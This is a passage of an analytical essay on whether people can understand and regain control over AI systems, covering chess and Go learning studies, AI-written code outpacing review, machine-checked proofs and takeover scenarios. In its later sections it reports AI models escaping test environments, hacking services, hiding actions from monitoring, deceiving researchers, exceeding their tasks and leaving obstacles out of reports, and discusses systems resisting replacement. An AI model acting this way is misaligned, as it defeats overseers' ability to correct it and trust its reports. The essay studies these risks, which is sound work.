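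Learning by trial and error is easier when the parts of a system don't all affect one another. Ashby considered a machine with fifty dials, each with twenty-five settings. If each dial controls its own part of the machine, and someone can tell when that part is right, she can find the correct settings in at most 1,250 trials. If every dial affects every part, she has about 10⁷⁰ combinations to search. Ashby thought the world people live in is mostly of the first kind, and that they take for granted that turning a page won't change the lights or move the table.

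This is perhaps the best reason to think an incomprehensible world would be harder to steer than a merely complicated one. Thousands of AI systems that kept adjusting to one another might resemble a machine in which every dial affects every part. It is uncertain whether an economy run by AI would be like that. Its designers could keep some parts separate, as engineers do with the circuits in a house, though this might make the economy less efficient.

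Finally, people have to recognise when they have got what they wanted. A resident can tell that her flat is warm, the tram came and her wages went up. These results also come quickly, and the means of changing them may stay familiar for years. Even in a world nobody understood, she could probably control these things much as she does now.

Residents would find it harder to use results to steer the city's long-term direction. They may not agree on what a decent city is, and the results would take decades to appear, long after the systems they had voted on were gone. People have never been very good at steering this kind of change, but they have been able to ask someone why a policy failed before trying another. When results come too late to learn from, residents would need either that kind of explanation or an assistant whose reports they had good reason to believe.

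## Can people keep up with what AI systems produce?

An explanation of why a policy failed would help the residents only if someone could understand it. AI systems already produce chess moves, computer code and mathematical proofs faster or better than people do, and researchers have begun to study how well people keep up. Keeping up can mean several things.

Suppose the planning system draws up a new tram timetable. A clerk with a map of the tracks can *check* it by confirming that no two trams need the same stretch of single track at once. An engineer who can *explain* it knows why the trams wait three minutes at the market and what would go wrong if they didn't. Someone trying to *foresee* its effects on society would have to predict how it will affect the market's shops, or people who work night shifts, over the next few years.

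People can have one of these abilities without the others. The clerk can check the timetable without knowing why the trams wait. The engineers who built the first cars could explain every part of them, but that didn't let them foresee what cars would do to cities. Understanding, as defined at the start, includes explaining and foreseeing but not checking.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

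The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether it contained chess knowledge that people lack, and whether people could learn it.

The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network. To find new concepts, they took positions in which the program had chosen one line of play over others it had searched. They then looked for the simplest pattern that was consistently stronger along the chosen line than along the others, or consistently weaker if the program seemed to be avoiding something.

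The researchers kept about 17 of every thousand candidate concepts they found. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns in human games described them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did.

Four grandmasters then each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried a new set built on the same concepts. The researchers reported the scores as percentages, which work out as follows.

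| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. Nobody solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, so the scores may have risen because the second set was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and some players mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

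The players' written comments are more informative than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and only then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. After seeing the idea, the grandmaster could explain how the pawn's advance had hurt Black's position. The same player then found AlphaZero's plan in two of the four new puzzles for that concept, after finding it in none of the first four.

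This is explanation in the full sense, because it tells a player what would have happened if White had played differently. But the selection was very favourable, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to another program. The 97.6 per cent of concepts that dropped out aren't necessarily beyond people, since that test didn't involve human pupils.

### Go players after AlphaGo

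The record is longer for the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a strong Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own best move.

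The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs, a move that departed from those sequences scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' index than other moves did. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Shin and colleagues looked for signs that players had memorised the programs' moves without understanding them, but memorising can't account for all of the improvement. About 40 per cent of moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too. Moves made after move 20 also improved, and by then 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence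 would not have helped.

The study compares players before and after a date and has no comparison group of players whom the programs didn't reach, so other changes in those years could have contributed. But a coincidence seems unlikely after six decades of little change. More importantly, the study measured how well people played, not whether they could explain their moves. A professional may have a much better feel for the board than her teacher had and be no better at explaining it. The players also got closer to one fixed program, which doesn't show that they would keep pace with programs that kept improving.

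Chess and Go offer close to the best possible conditions for learning. The rules never change, and a program can grade every move. Players also have a strong reason to learn, because they have to find the moves themselves in tournaments. An office worker whose AI system has produced something that works has less reason to learn, because they can move on to the next task.

A randomised trial suggests that this matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the results of the trial, in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, and weren't significantly faster on average. The grandmasters, by contrast, had to attempt each puzzle before they saw the answer and then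 solve new ones alone. That may well be why they learned, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

Randomisation is valuable here because ordinary comparisons are hard to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who did much better on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap might have had little to do with AI.

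### More code than people can review

AI systems now write most of the new code at the companies that build them. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its shared programs in May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google put their own shares at 75 per cent or more.

The best evidence on how this affects human review comes from a different company, a medium-sized software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 *pull requests* from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged, or added to the program. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per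 engineer within a year.

The firm met its target after ten months. By then the total number of changes was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of them were labelled as written by AI. The number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

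Those percentages understate what happened because the total was also growing. Together, the figures give a rough picture of what became of every hundred changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than ever, but the number of changes that no colleague had looked at rose about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, covering about 84 per cent of all changes by the end, up from about 19 per cent. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

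The code doesn't seem to have got worse. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers were still checking the AI-written changes, which drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

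He and colleagues caution that they studied only one company, which was keen on AI and set no limit on its AI spending. They did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and their measures of quality would miss a serious incident or code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also did not test what the developers understood. A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read every line and had nothing to add, so the number of comments is only a proxy for understanding.

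*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most AI-assisted changes were closed without explicit review. Without AI, outsiders to a project usually waited longer for approval than core members did, but their AI-assisted changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' AI-assisted changes.

The people responsible for the code had too much of it to keep up with, but nothing in these findings suggests that it was too difficult for them. Bodkin and colleagues expect that, in general, the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is beyond an expert. For the tram line, hiring more planners, or making fewer plans and reading them, would help if the several thousand pages are merely long, but not if the reasoning is beyond anyone. Nearly all the evidence from code points to a problem of volume, and the evidence from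 games suggests that experts can learn more from a superhuman system than they might have feared, given enough time with it. So the gap in understanding seems to be widening at present mainly because people have too little time and too little reason to close it.

### When approval becomes a habit

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings scientists together to agree on shared principles, declared that AI systems should be unable to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly agree and take part. The rule does little if people approve whatever they are sent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues) argue that current ways of building and deploying AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, help to weaken human oversight.

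Even a conscientious person could start approving changes without checking them carefully. Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day to review ten changes, or twelve minutes for each. If twenty arrive, she has six minutes for each. If nineteen of the twenty would have been fine anyway, approving them quickly will seldom get her into trouble, while taking longer holds up her colleagues every time. After a few months, she may find it hard to say what her approval adds.

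Some people at the leading AI companies describe having trouble keeping up. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who realises, on days when everything breaks, that they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code now and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said there was no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. These individual remarks may not be typical, but none of the three people had an obvious reason to exaggerate their confusion.

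In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do all of this supervision without understanding the work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a further stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception".

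This is very close to the view that people can steer using AI systems they don't understand, and the people putting it into practice know those systems as well as anyone. The approach works as long as someone notices the exceptions. People will notice when a program crashes, but they may miss an experiment that gives a plausible, wrong answer.

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to preserve some human understanding. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change in how a company trains its models, and question the team responsible for perhaps ninety minutes, as examiners question a doctoral student. The team could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person in the room would have to know what it does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. If nobody did, the company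 would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until somebody did.

The auditors would not need to examine every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that fails. If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Regulators already test what nuclear operators and pilots know in a comparable way. Bodkin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

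According to the proposal, no AI company is known to require people to demonstrate understanding before going ahead, so how well the audits would work is unknown. If only one company adopted them, it would slow down while its rivals did not. Still, the proposed standard is sensible because it requires understanding spread across a team, which is how people have always understood large projects.

A manager who can't follow a program may still have good reason to accept it if it passes a thorough set of tests that somebody else wrote, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far when they call approving something without understanding it meaningless. The value of the manager's approval depends on the quality of the tests, which can be nearly perfect in one field.

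### Proofs that a machine can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about three hours of computing each.

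Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics so exactly that a program can check every step. The program accepts a proof only if each line follows from a small set of basic rules and the lines before it. An author who wants to leave a gap for later has to mark it with the word "sorry". Quartz reported that the Lean files for ten earlier results, which OpenAI published in August, contained no "sorry", so no step was missing.

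A reader with no training in the subject can therefore run the checker and be almost certain that the theorem follows from the rules, without having to trust the model, OpenAI or a referee. This is a great improvement on February 2026, when OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented the company's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

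But she still has to check that the theorem means what she thinks it means. The city council might ask for a proof that its transport fund can never go into debt. Suppose whoever translates the request into Lean records the balance as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because there is no lower natural number. The recorded balance therefore can't fall below zero however much the city spends, and the checker will accept a proof that doesn't show whether the real fund can go into debt. Someone has to read the formal statement and notice the mistake. That is far less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the question and Lean.

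The certificate also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. A very old result shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Algebra can prove this. Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the pattern continues. Anyone who knows some algebra can check that proof line by line and still feel they don't understand why the pattern holds.

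Dots show why consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always add up to a square. Three dots placed around two sides of a single dot make a two-by-two square, and five more make a three-by-three square. Each odd number supplies the L-shaped border needed for the next square. Someone who has seen this can also answer questions the algebra doesn't address. For example, she knows that without the 1, the total will always be one short of a square, because a corner dot is missing. A long proof in Lean may contain an idea as simple as the dots, but the checker doesn't identify it, and a person may need months to find it.

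Mathematicians have reacted to OpenAI's announcements with interest and unease. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, some criticised the company in September for saying that its model had solved more than a hundred open problems without identifying them. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the October release said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but had not endorsed the findings. The claimed solutions include one to a problem about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Nobody outside the company had yet confirmed the claims, and OpenAI says that some proofs without a Lean version may contain errors.

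OpenAI seems to accept that work remains after a proof has been checked. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families, and promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about the August proofs, says that the mathematical arguments were the model's own, but that OpenAI's staff took responsibility for their correctness. The staff could honestly do so because Lean had checked the arguments, but that check would not justify taking responsibility for an explanation of them.

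Here too, much of the difficulty is quantity. At three hours each, 722 manuscripts take about 90 days of computing, not counting time spent on problems the model failed to solve. Experts commonly need months or years to review one major result. One team spending six months on each of the 372 families would need 186 years, and a hundred teams would need nearly two. Most of the results won't deserve that much attention, and mathematicians can wait, since a theorem stays true while they work out why. But a city whose planning system produced 372 unexplained decisions would have to live with them while people tried to understand them.

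The city also can't get certificates of this kind for most of what it cares about, because nobody knows how to define something like "good for the people at the harbour" in Lean. The council could perhaps obtain a proof that a timetable never puts two trams on the same track, since the track, the trams and the clock are all easy to describe exactly.

### Understanding the systems themselves

People who can't keep up with the output might focus on the AI systems themselves. A few people who knew how the planning system worked, and whether its answers were honest, could vouch for decisions they had never read.

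Nobody is in that position for most current AI systems. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, explain that designers don't write an AI system's behaviour into its code, and that nobody can yet work out the behaviour from the code or from the enormous number of values adjusted in training. The comprehension audits would require engineers to thoroughly understand how they had built and tested a model, but not to explain why it behaves as it does, because the whole industry has only a limited understanding of that. A company could therefore pass every audit and still not know what its model would do.

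Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think people may be losing the chance to understand AI systems. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI is advancing faster than people's grasp of how it works, and that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems. Meanwhile, the systems are getting better at modelling people, including their fears and their need to belong. If that is right, the council will find it harder to check its AI adviser by questioning it, because the council will understand the adviser less while the adviser gets better at predicting what will reassure the council.

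This argument is about where things are heading and doesn't measure how fast. The chess study offers a modest reason for hope, because Schut and colleagues found patterns inside AlphaZero that nobody had put there, and people learned from them. But the study covered only chess, where the rules are fixed and the researchers could test on new positions whether a pattern was useful. They were also looking for ideas that would help a player. Vouching for a planning system would require finding out whether its reports reflect the information it has, which is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

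People will probably use AI for this work too, as they already do for reviewing code. An AI system could read every file, answer questions at any hour and suit its explanations to the listener. This kind of help worked well for the grandmasters and the Go players, who could test a lesson by playing the moves. Someone who asks one copy of a model to explain another copy's work has no such test unless she can check at least part of the explanation herself.

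### Foreseeing the effects on society

None of these studies tested whether people could foresee how an AI system's work would affect society. Grandmasters learned what would follow from a bishop's move, but only within a chess game. The software firm's researchers looked for bug fixes over two weeks and for changes that developers undid, and they say they could not measure how much the new code accomplished. Lean can certify that a theorem is true, but that does not help anyone predict what people will do with it.

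People can have the other two abilities and still lack foresight. The software firm is a small example. Its developers could presumably explain most of their own changes, and the number of merged changes was easy to check. But the target had a large side effect, as machines took over much of the reviewing. No single change caused this shift, and the count the firm used to measure its success didn't reflect it. Outside researchers needed two years of records to describe it.

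Researchers who worry about AI systems improving AI systems face the same difficulty when they try to define in advance what would be going too far. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) surveyed 25 AI researchers, and Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to mark. A line that people can check is a proxy for the danger they fear and may fail to detect it.

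People were poor at predicting the effects of their decisions before AI existed. Economists who understand how a tax works still disagree about what it will do, so AI may have less understanding to take away here than in programming or mathematics. AI could even help, since the council might use a good model of the city to foresee problems for the shops at the market before changing the timetable. But people would have to know when to trust the model's forecasts, and they can build up a record of its accuracy only as fast as those forecasts can be checked against events.

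Researchers could test this more directly than they have. They might give two groups of transport planners the same AI-written plan, one with an explanation and one without, and ask both to predict how various changes to the plan would affect passenger numbers. The city would then make one of those changes, chosen at random. If the planners with the explanation predicted better, it had given them some real understanding, but if they were more confident without being more accurate, they had only an illusion of it. The test might take a few months for a bus route, but it would take ten years for the harbour line.

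## Could lost control be regained?

Suppose the ten years pass and the residents learn that closing the harbour line was a mistake. If the tracks are still there and somebody can drive a tram, the residents can reopen the line, having lost ten years of service. But by then the city may have sold the land, and the planning system may have put the schools, clinics and housing where they suit a city without a harbour district. Reopening the line might then do more harm than leaving it closed.

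### When a loss becomes a catastrophe

Lost control can be easy or hard to regain. If people lose control of their city and regain it after twenty years, they have been harmed, perhaps terribly, but they can repair some of the damage. If they never regain it, the loss also harms every later generation, including people who would have chosen quite differently.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as permanent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, summarises his definition as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A comfortable world that nobody can steer would meet this definition only if people need some say over their future to thrive. A welfarist who thinks the residents' lives are excellent could agree that they will never govern themselves again but deny that this is a catastrophe.

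Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent human disempowerment as an outcome in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way of restoring it, even if people survive and prosper. Delegation alone doesn't amount to this, because people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the arrangement. Whether the council has lost control therefore depends less on how many decisions it has handed over than on what would happen if it tried to take one back. Even a clear legal right to switch off the planning system wouldn't give the council a realistic way to regain control if using it would force the hospitals to close the same night.

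Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single event, "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause one through many smaller disruptions, which weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. The city could likewise lose the ability to regain control without any decisive moment, even if it never collapses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the residents have lost control and have a 10 per cent chance of regaining it in the next decade. If they have the same chance in every later decade, they will almost certainly regain control eventually, and the chance that they do so within a century is about 65 per cent. If the chance halves each decade because they grow more dependent on the systems, the chance that they ever regain control is only about 19 per cent, and nobody could identify the decade in which the loss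 became permanent.

### Would people repair the damage or lose everything?

Carl Shulman doubted that people would spend long in the state that Christiano's 2019 post describes, in which they live well but can't steer the world. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, such as the way Facebook manipulates its users to get more clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo it, he expected things to keep getting worse until they had lost nearly all control over the future.

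Shulman could imagine the world staying divided between human and machine states. AI systems might take over some countries before the rest had solved the alignment problem. For example, the United States and China might fall to AI systems while Japan kept control of its AI assistants and its robot army.

Christiano didn't answer this last comment, but he had already conceded that the in-between period might last only about a year before an AI takeover. If AI had built a structure around the sun by 2050 to capture its energy, he wrote, hardly anyone would care what had happened in 2048. He wrote about the period anyway because he thought it contained people's last chance to act. A short in-between period supports Shulman's prediction, which was mainly about where the world would end up, but Christiano's warning still matters because it was mainly about when people could still change that.

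Another commenter, SoerenMind, questioned whether fairly aligned systems could do the repairs. A somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan would most plausibly work if people could check the solutions, but then supervising AI would already be fairly easy. SoerenMind allowed for a more hopeful possibility, in which people build a system somewhat smarter than themselves and somewhat aligned, and each system then helps build a better one.

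A long series of such improvements is fragile if nobody can check each step. Suppose each new system has a 95 per cent chance of being at least as well aligned as the one before. The chance that twenty successive systems all meet that standard is about 36 per cent. The odds would be much better if people who noticed a bad step could go back to the previous system and try again. So Shulman's repairs, like most of the other proposals for living with AI systems, depend on somebody noticing when a step has gone wrong.

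Shulman's argument also assumes that people who could repair the damage would repair it. Facebook is an awkward example for him, because governments could have restricted that kind of manipulation by law, without any help from AI, and by 2019 they mostly had not. People may live for a long time with a problem they could fix. That seems especially likely while they are getting richer, as they are in Christiano's scenario.

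In 2021 Richard Ngo asked Christiano why people who were merely living under badly aligned systems couldn't keep working on alignment and replace those systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they could keep trying and failing, because the problem might be very hard or even impossible. People might also organise the work badly, and he thought it plausible that a billion dollars a year would go mostly to irrelevant research. Serious investment might not begin until five or ten years before AI started to change the world too quickly for anyone to follow.

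Christiano thought that when people finally tried to replace the systems, either the systems would resist or everything would look fine to people, because they had permanently lost the ability to perceive what was happening in the real world or to act on it. In the second case, people might order a change, see reports that it had happened, and have no reason to try again because they believed they had succeeded.

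It is hard to believe this about everything. A resident who orders the harbour line reopened can walk down to the harbour and see whether a tram comes. She cannot check so easily what the banks' systems are doing with her savings, let alone what machines are building on the Moon. Christiano thought people would be especially cut off from events away from Earth. People could therefore keep control of what they can see for themselves and lose control of everything else without knowing it.

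Even a society that couldn't recover from a failure might never suffer one. Ngo pointed out that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. He expected the most influential AI systems to police one another, because they would have the most to lose from a breakdown. Wei Dai replied that a breakdown might be the fastest way for them to gain more. Something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. We can't tell from either comparison how AI systems would behave, but Ngo's illustrates that showing a failure would be permanent doesn't show that it is likely.

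### How each handover makes the next more necessary

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how people could lose the ability to take back control although nobody meant to give it up. Their paper is mostly about national security, but this part of it begins in the office:

1. Companies use AI systems to write emails and do routine administration, because rivals who do so are faster.
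2. Business speeds up until people can't keep pace without AI, so companies give it whole projects, then departments and supply chains.
3. People lose the skills they would need to take over again.
4. Essential services come to depend on the systems, so switching them off would cost people their livelihoods.

Each step toward relying on AI gives people a reason to take the next one and makes it harder to go back. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI could not compete with one that has it. Kulveit and colleagues' account of disempowerment relies on similar competition, but Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on the growing difficulty of shutting AI down.

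The price of regaining control could rise faster than people expect. Suppose a city hands its services over to automated systems one at a time, and each handover saves a million a year. Every system exchanges information with every other, and replacing each of these connections would cost a million if people took over again.

| Services handed over | Saving each year, in millions | Cost of undoing the connections, in millions |
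|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |

The tenth handover saves no more than the first, but it adds nine million to the cost of withdrawing. The council will probably overlook this, because it pays that cost only if it tries to withdraw. After ten handovers, withdrawing would use up four and a half years of savings, and the city would also lose the ten million it had been saving each year.

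The result depends on every system being connected to every other. If each exchanged information only with the next in line, ten services would have nine connections, and undoing them would cost nine million. The council could require this simpler arrangement, though it might have to give up some of the savings.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which people can't shut off without immense harm. The comparison is less gloomy than they intend, because people who can't do without electricity still have a good deal of control over how they get it. They can replace a coal plant with a wind farm without interrupting the supply. A city that couldn't live without AI might likewise be able to change its AI systems one by one. It would need to know what each system does for the others, or at least have a replacement that does the same job. Having rival suppliers would help. Depending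 on AI is dangerous mainly when nobody can replace or alter the system in use.

The claim about lost skills also needs more support, because Hendrycks and colleagues offer no measurements. The trial in which developers learned less about a programming library when they used AI is only indirect evidence, because those developers were learning something new. To find out whether experienced people lose a skill, researchers would have to test them without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never used it.

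A skill that has clearly declined may still be recoverable. A tram driver who has spent five years watching screens may be rusty, but she could probably drive safely again after some practice, and she could teach somebody else. Recovery would be harder if the city stopped training drivers and the last of them retired. It would then have to relearn the job from manuals and old vehicles, perhaps during an emergency. Skills that people can practise alone, such as reading a balance sheet, would be easier to recover than those that need a whole organisation, such as running a railway.

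### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Developers can still stop their most advanced systems, at least for a short time. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the pause, early evidence that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with its own attacks, and expand its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued with smaller ones. OpenAI said in its own statement that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and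 delays to frontier research".

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws. Some let the agents move between systems and reach the live internet, and others let them communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, after eleven days.

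This is a small example of what Shulman expected, since OpenAI used AI to repair the defences against AI. It also fits SoerenMind's condition, because people could check the results. Engineers can test whether a repair has blocked an agent's route to the internet, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a planning system is serving a city well.

Outsiders have not confirmed everything OpenAI has announced about this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

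OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

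On 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) describes some stronger protections, including Control Room, a central system that monitors the models and can stop them. OpenAI also made the models refuse more requests for help with hacking, although this hindered some legitimate security research.

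But one of the reasons for holding back the earlier model remained. OpenAI said in its safety report that, when describing their work, the new models more often left out obstacles they had run into, and that it was investigating why. People who supervise a system by reading its reports can't act on problems that the reports leave out. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

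### Stopping is easier than steering

Stopping a system often takes little understanding of it. OpenAI stopped its training runs without being able to explain everything its models did. A passenger who knows nothing about trams can pull the emergency brake, which is valuable if the tram is about to hit someone.

The brake is useful because a stationary tram is usually safe. A pilot can't make an aircraft safe by switching off its engines in flight, and the city can't make its power grid or hospitals safe by shutting them down. OpenAI had an easier choice, because nobody's heating or medical care depended on a training run, and the company kept its products available to customers. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers can stop work on new systems for a time, but much weaker evidence that a society could switch off systems it already depends on.

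After stopping, people still have to decide what to change. In September OpenAI knew that the model had used a configuration error, and it could look for similar errors. If the council switched off its planning system without knowing what had gone wrong, it could leave the last plan in force, go back to an old one, or turn the system on again without knowing whether the fault would recur. Switching it off would have prevented some new mistakes, but the council would be no better at steering the city in the direction residents wanted. A halt helps people steer only if they can use the time to work out a better course.

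People may also come to need AI to stop other AI systems. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This could make the safeguards much faster and more thorough, as the escape tests suggest. But an engineer who wanted to halt one system might then have to trust another system's account of what the first was doing.

### The price of stopping alone

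A company that pauses also gives its rivals time to catch up. When Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the November launch, Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until the following year. Both companies had said that pacing AI development would make sense. The report does not show that competition decided the launch date, but a company in OpenAI's position had strong reasons not to wait.

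Competition sometimes gives a company reason to stop a model. Businesses are unlikely to want a model that exceeds its instructions and gives a misleading account of its work, so OpenAI may have protected its sales by cancelling the release. If customers liked a model but it was slowly making society harder to steer, it is harder to see who would reward the company for stopping it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt between countries would fail. Armies want many of the dangerous capabilities that would prompt a halt, and no one can yet verify that a rival has stopped. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without a guarantee that others will do the same. But those pauses lasted eleven days and two weeks, and covered only part of the company's work. A company might accept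 such short delays and still refuse to stop for two years.

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to deter one another by threatening sabotage rather than relying on promises. If one country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. Such threats might prevent a reckless race, although a misjudged attack could start a war. They would do little for people who already depended on AI, because no country could safely sabotage the systems that kept its own hospitals running. Sabotage can also only interrupt a project, so somebody would still have to decide what to build in its place.

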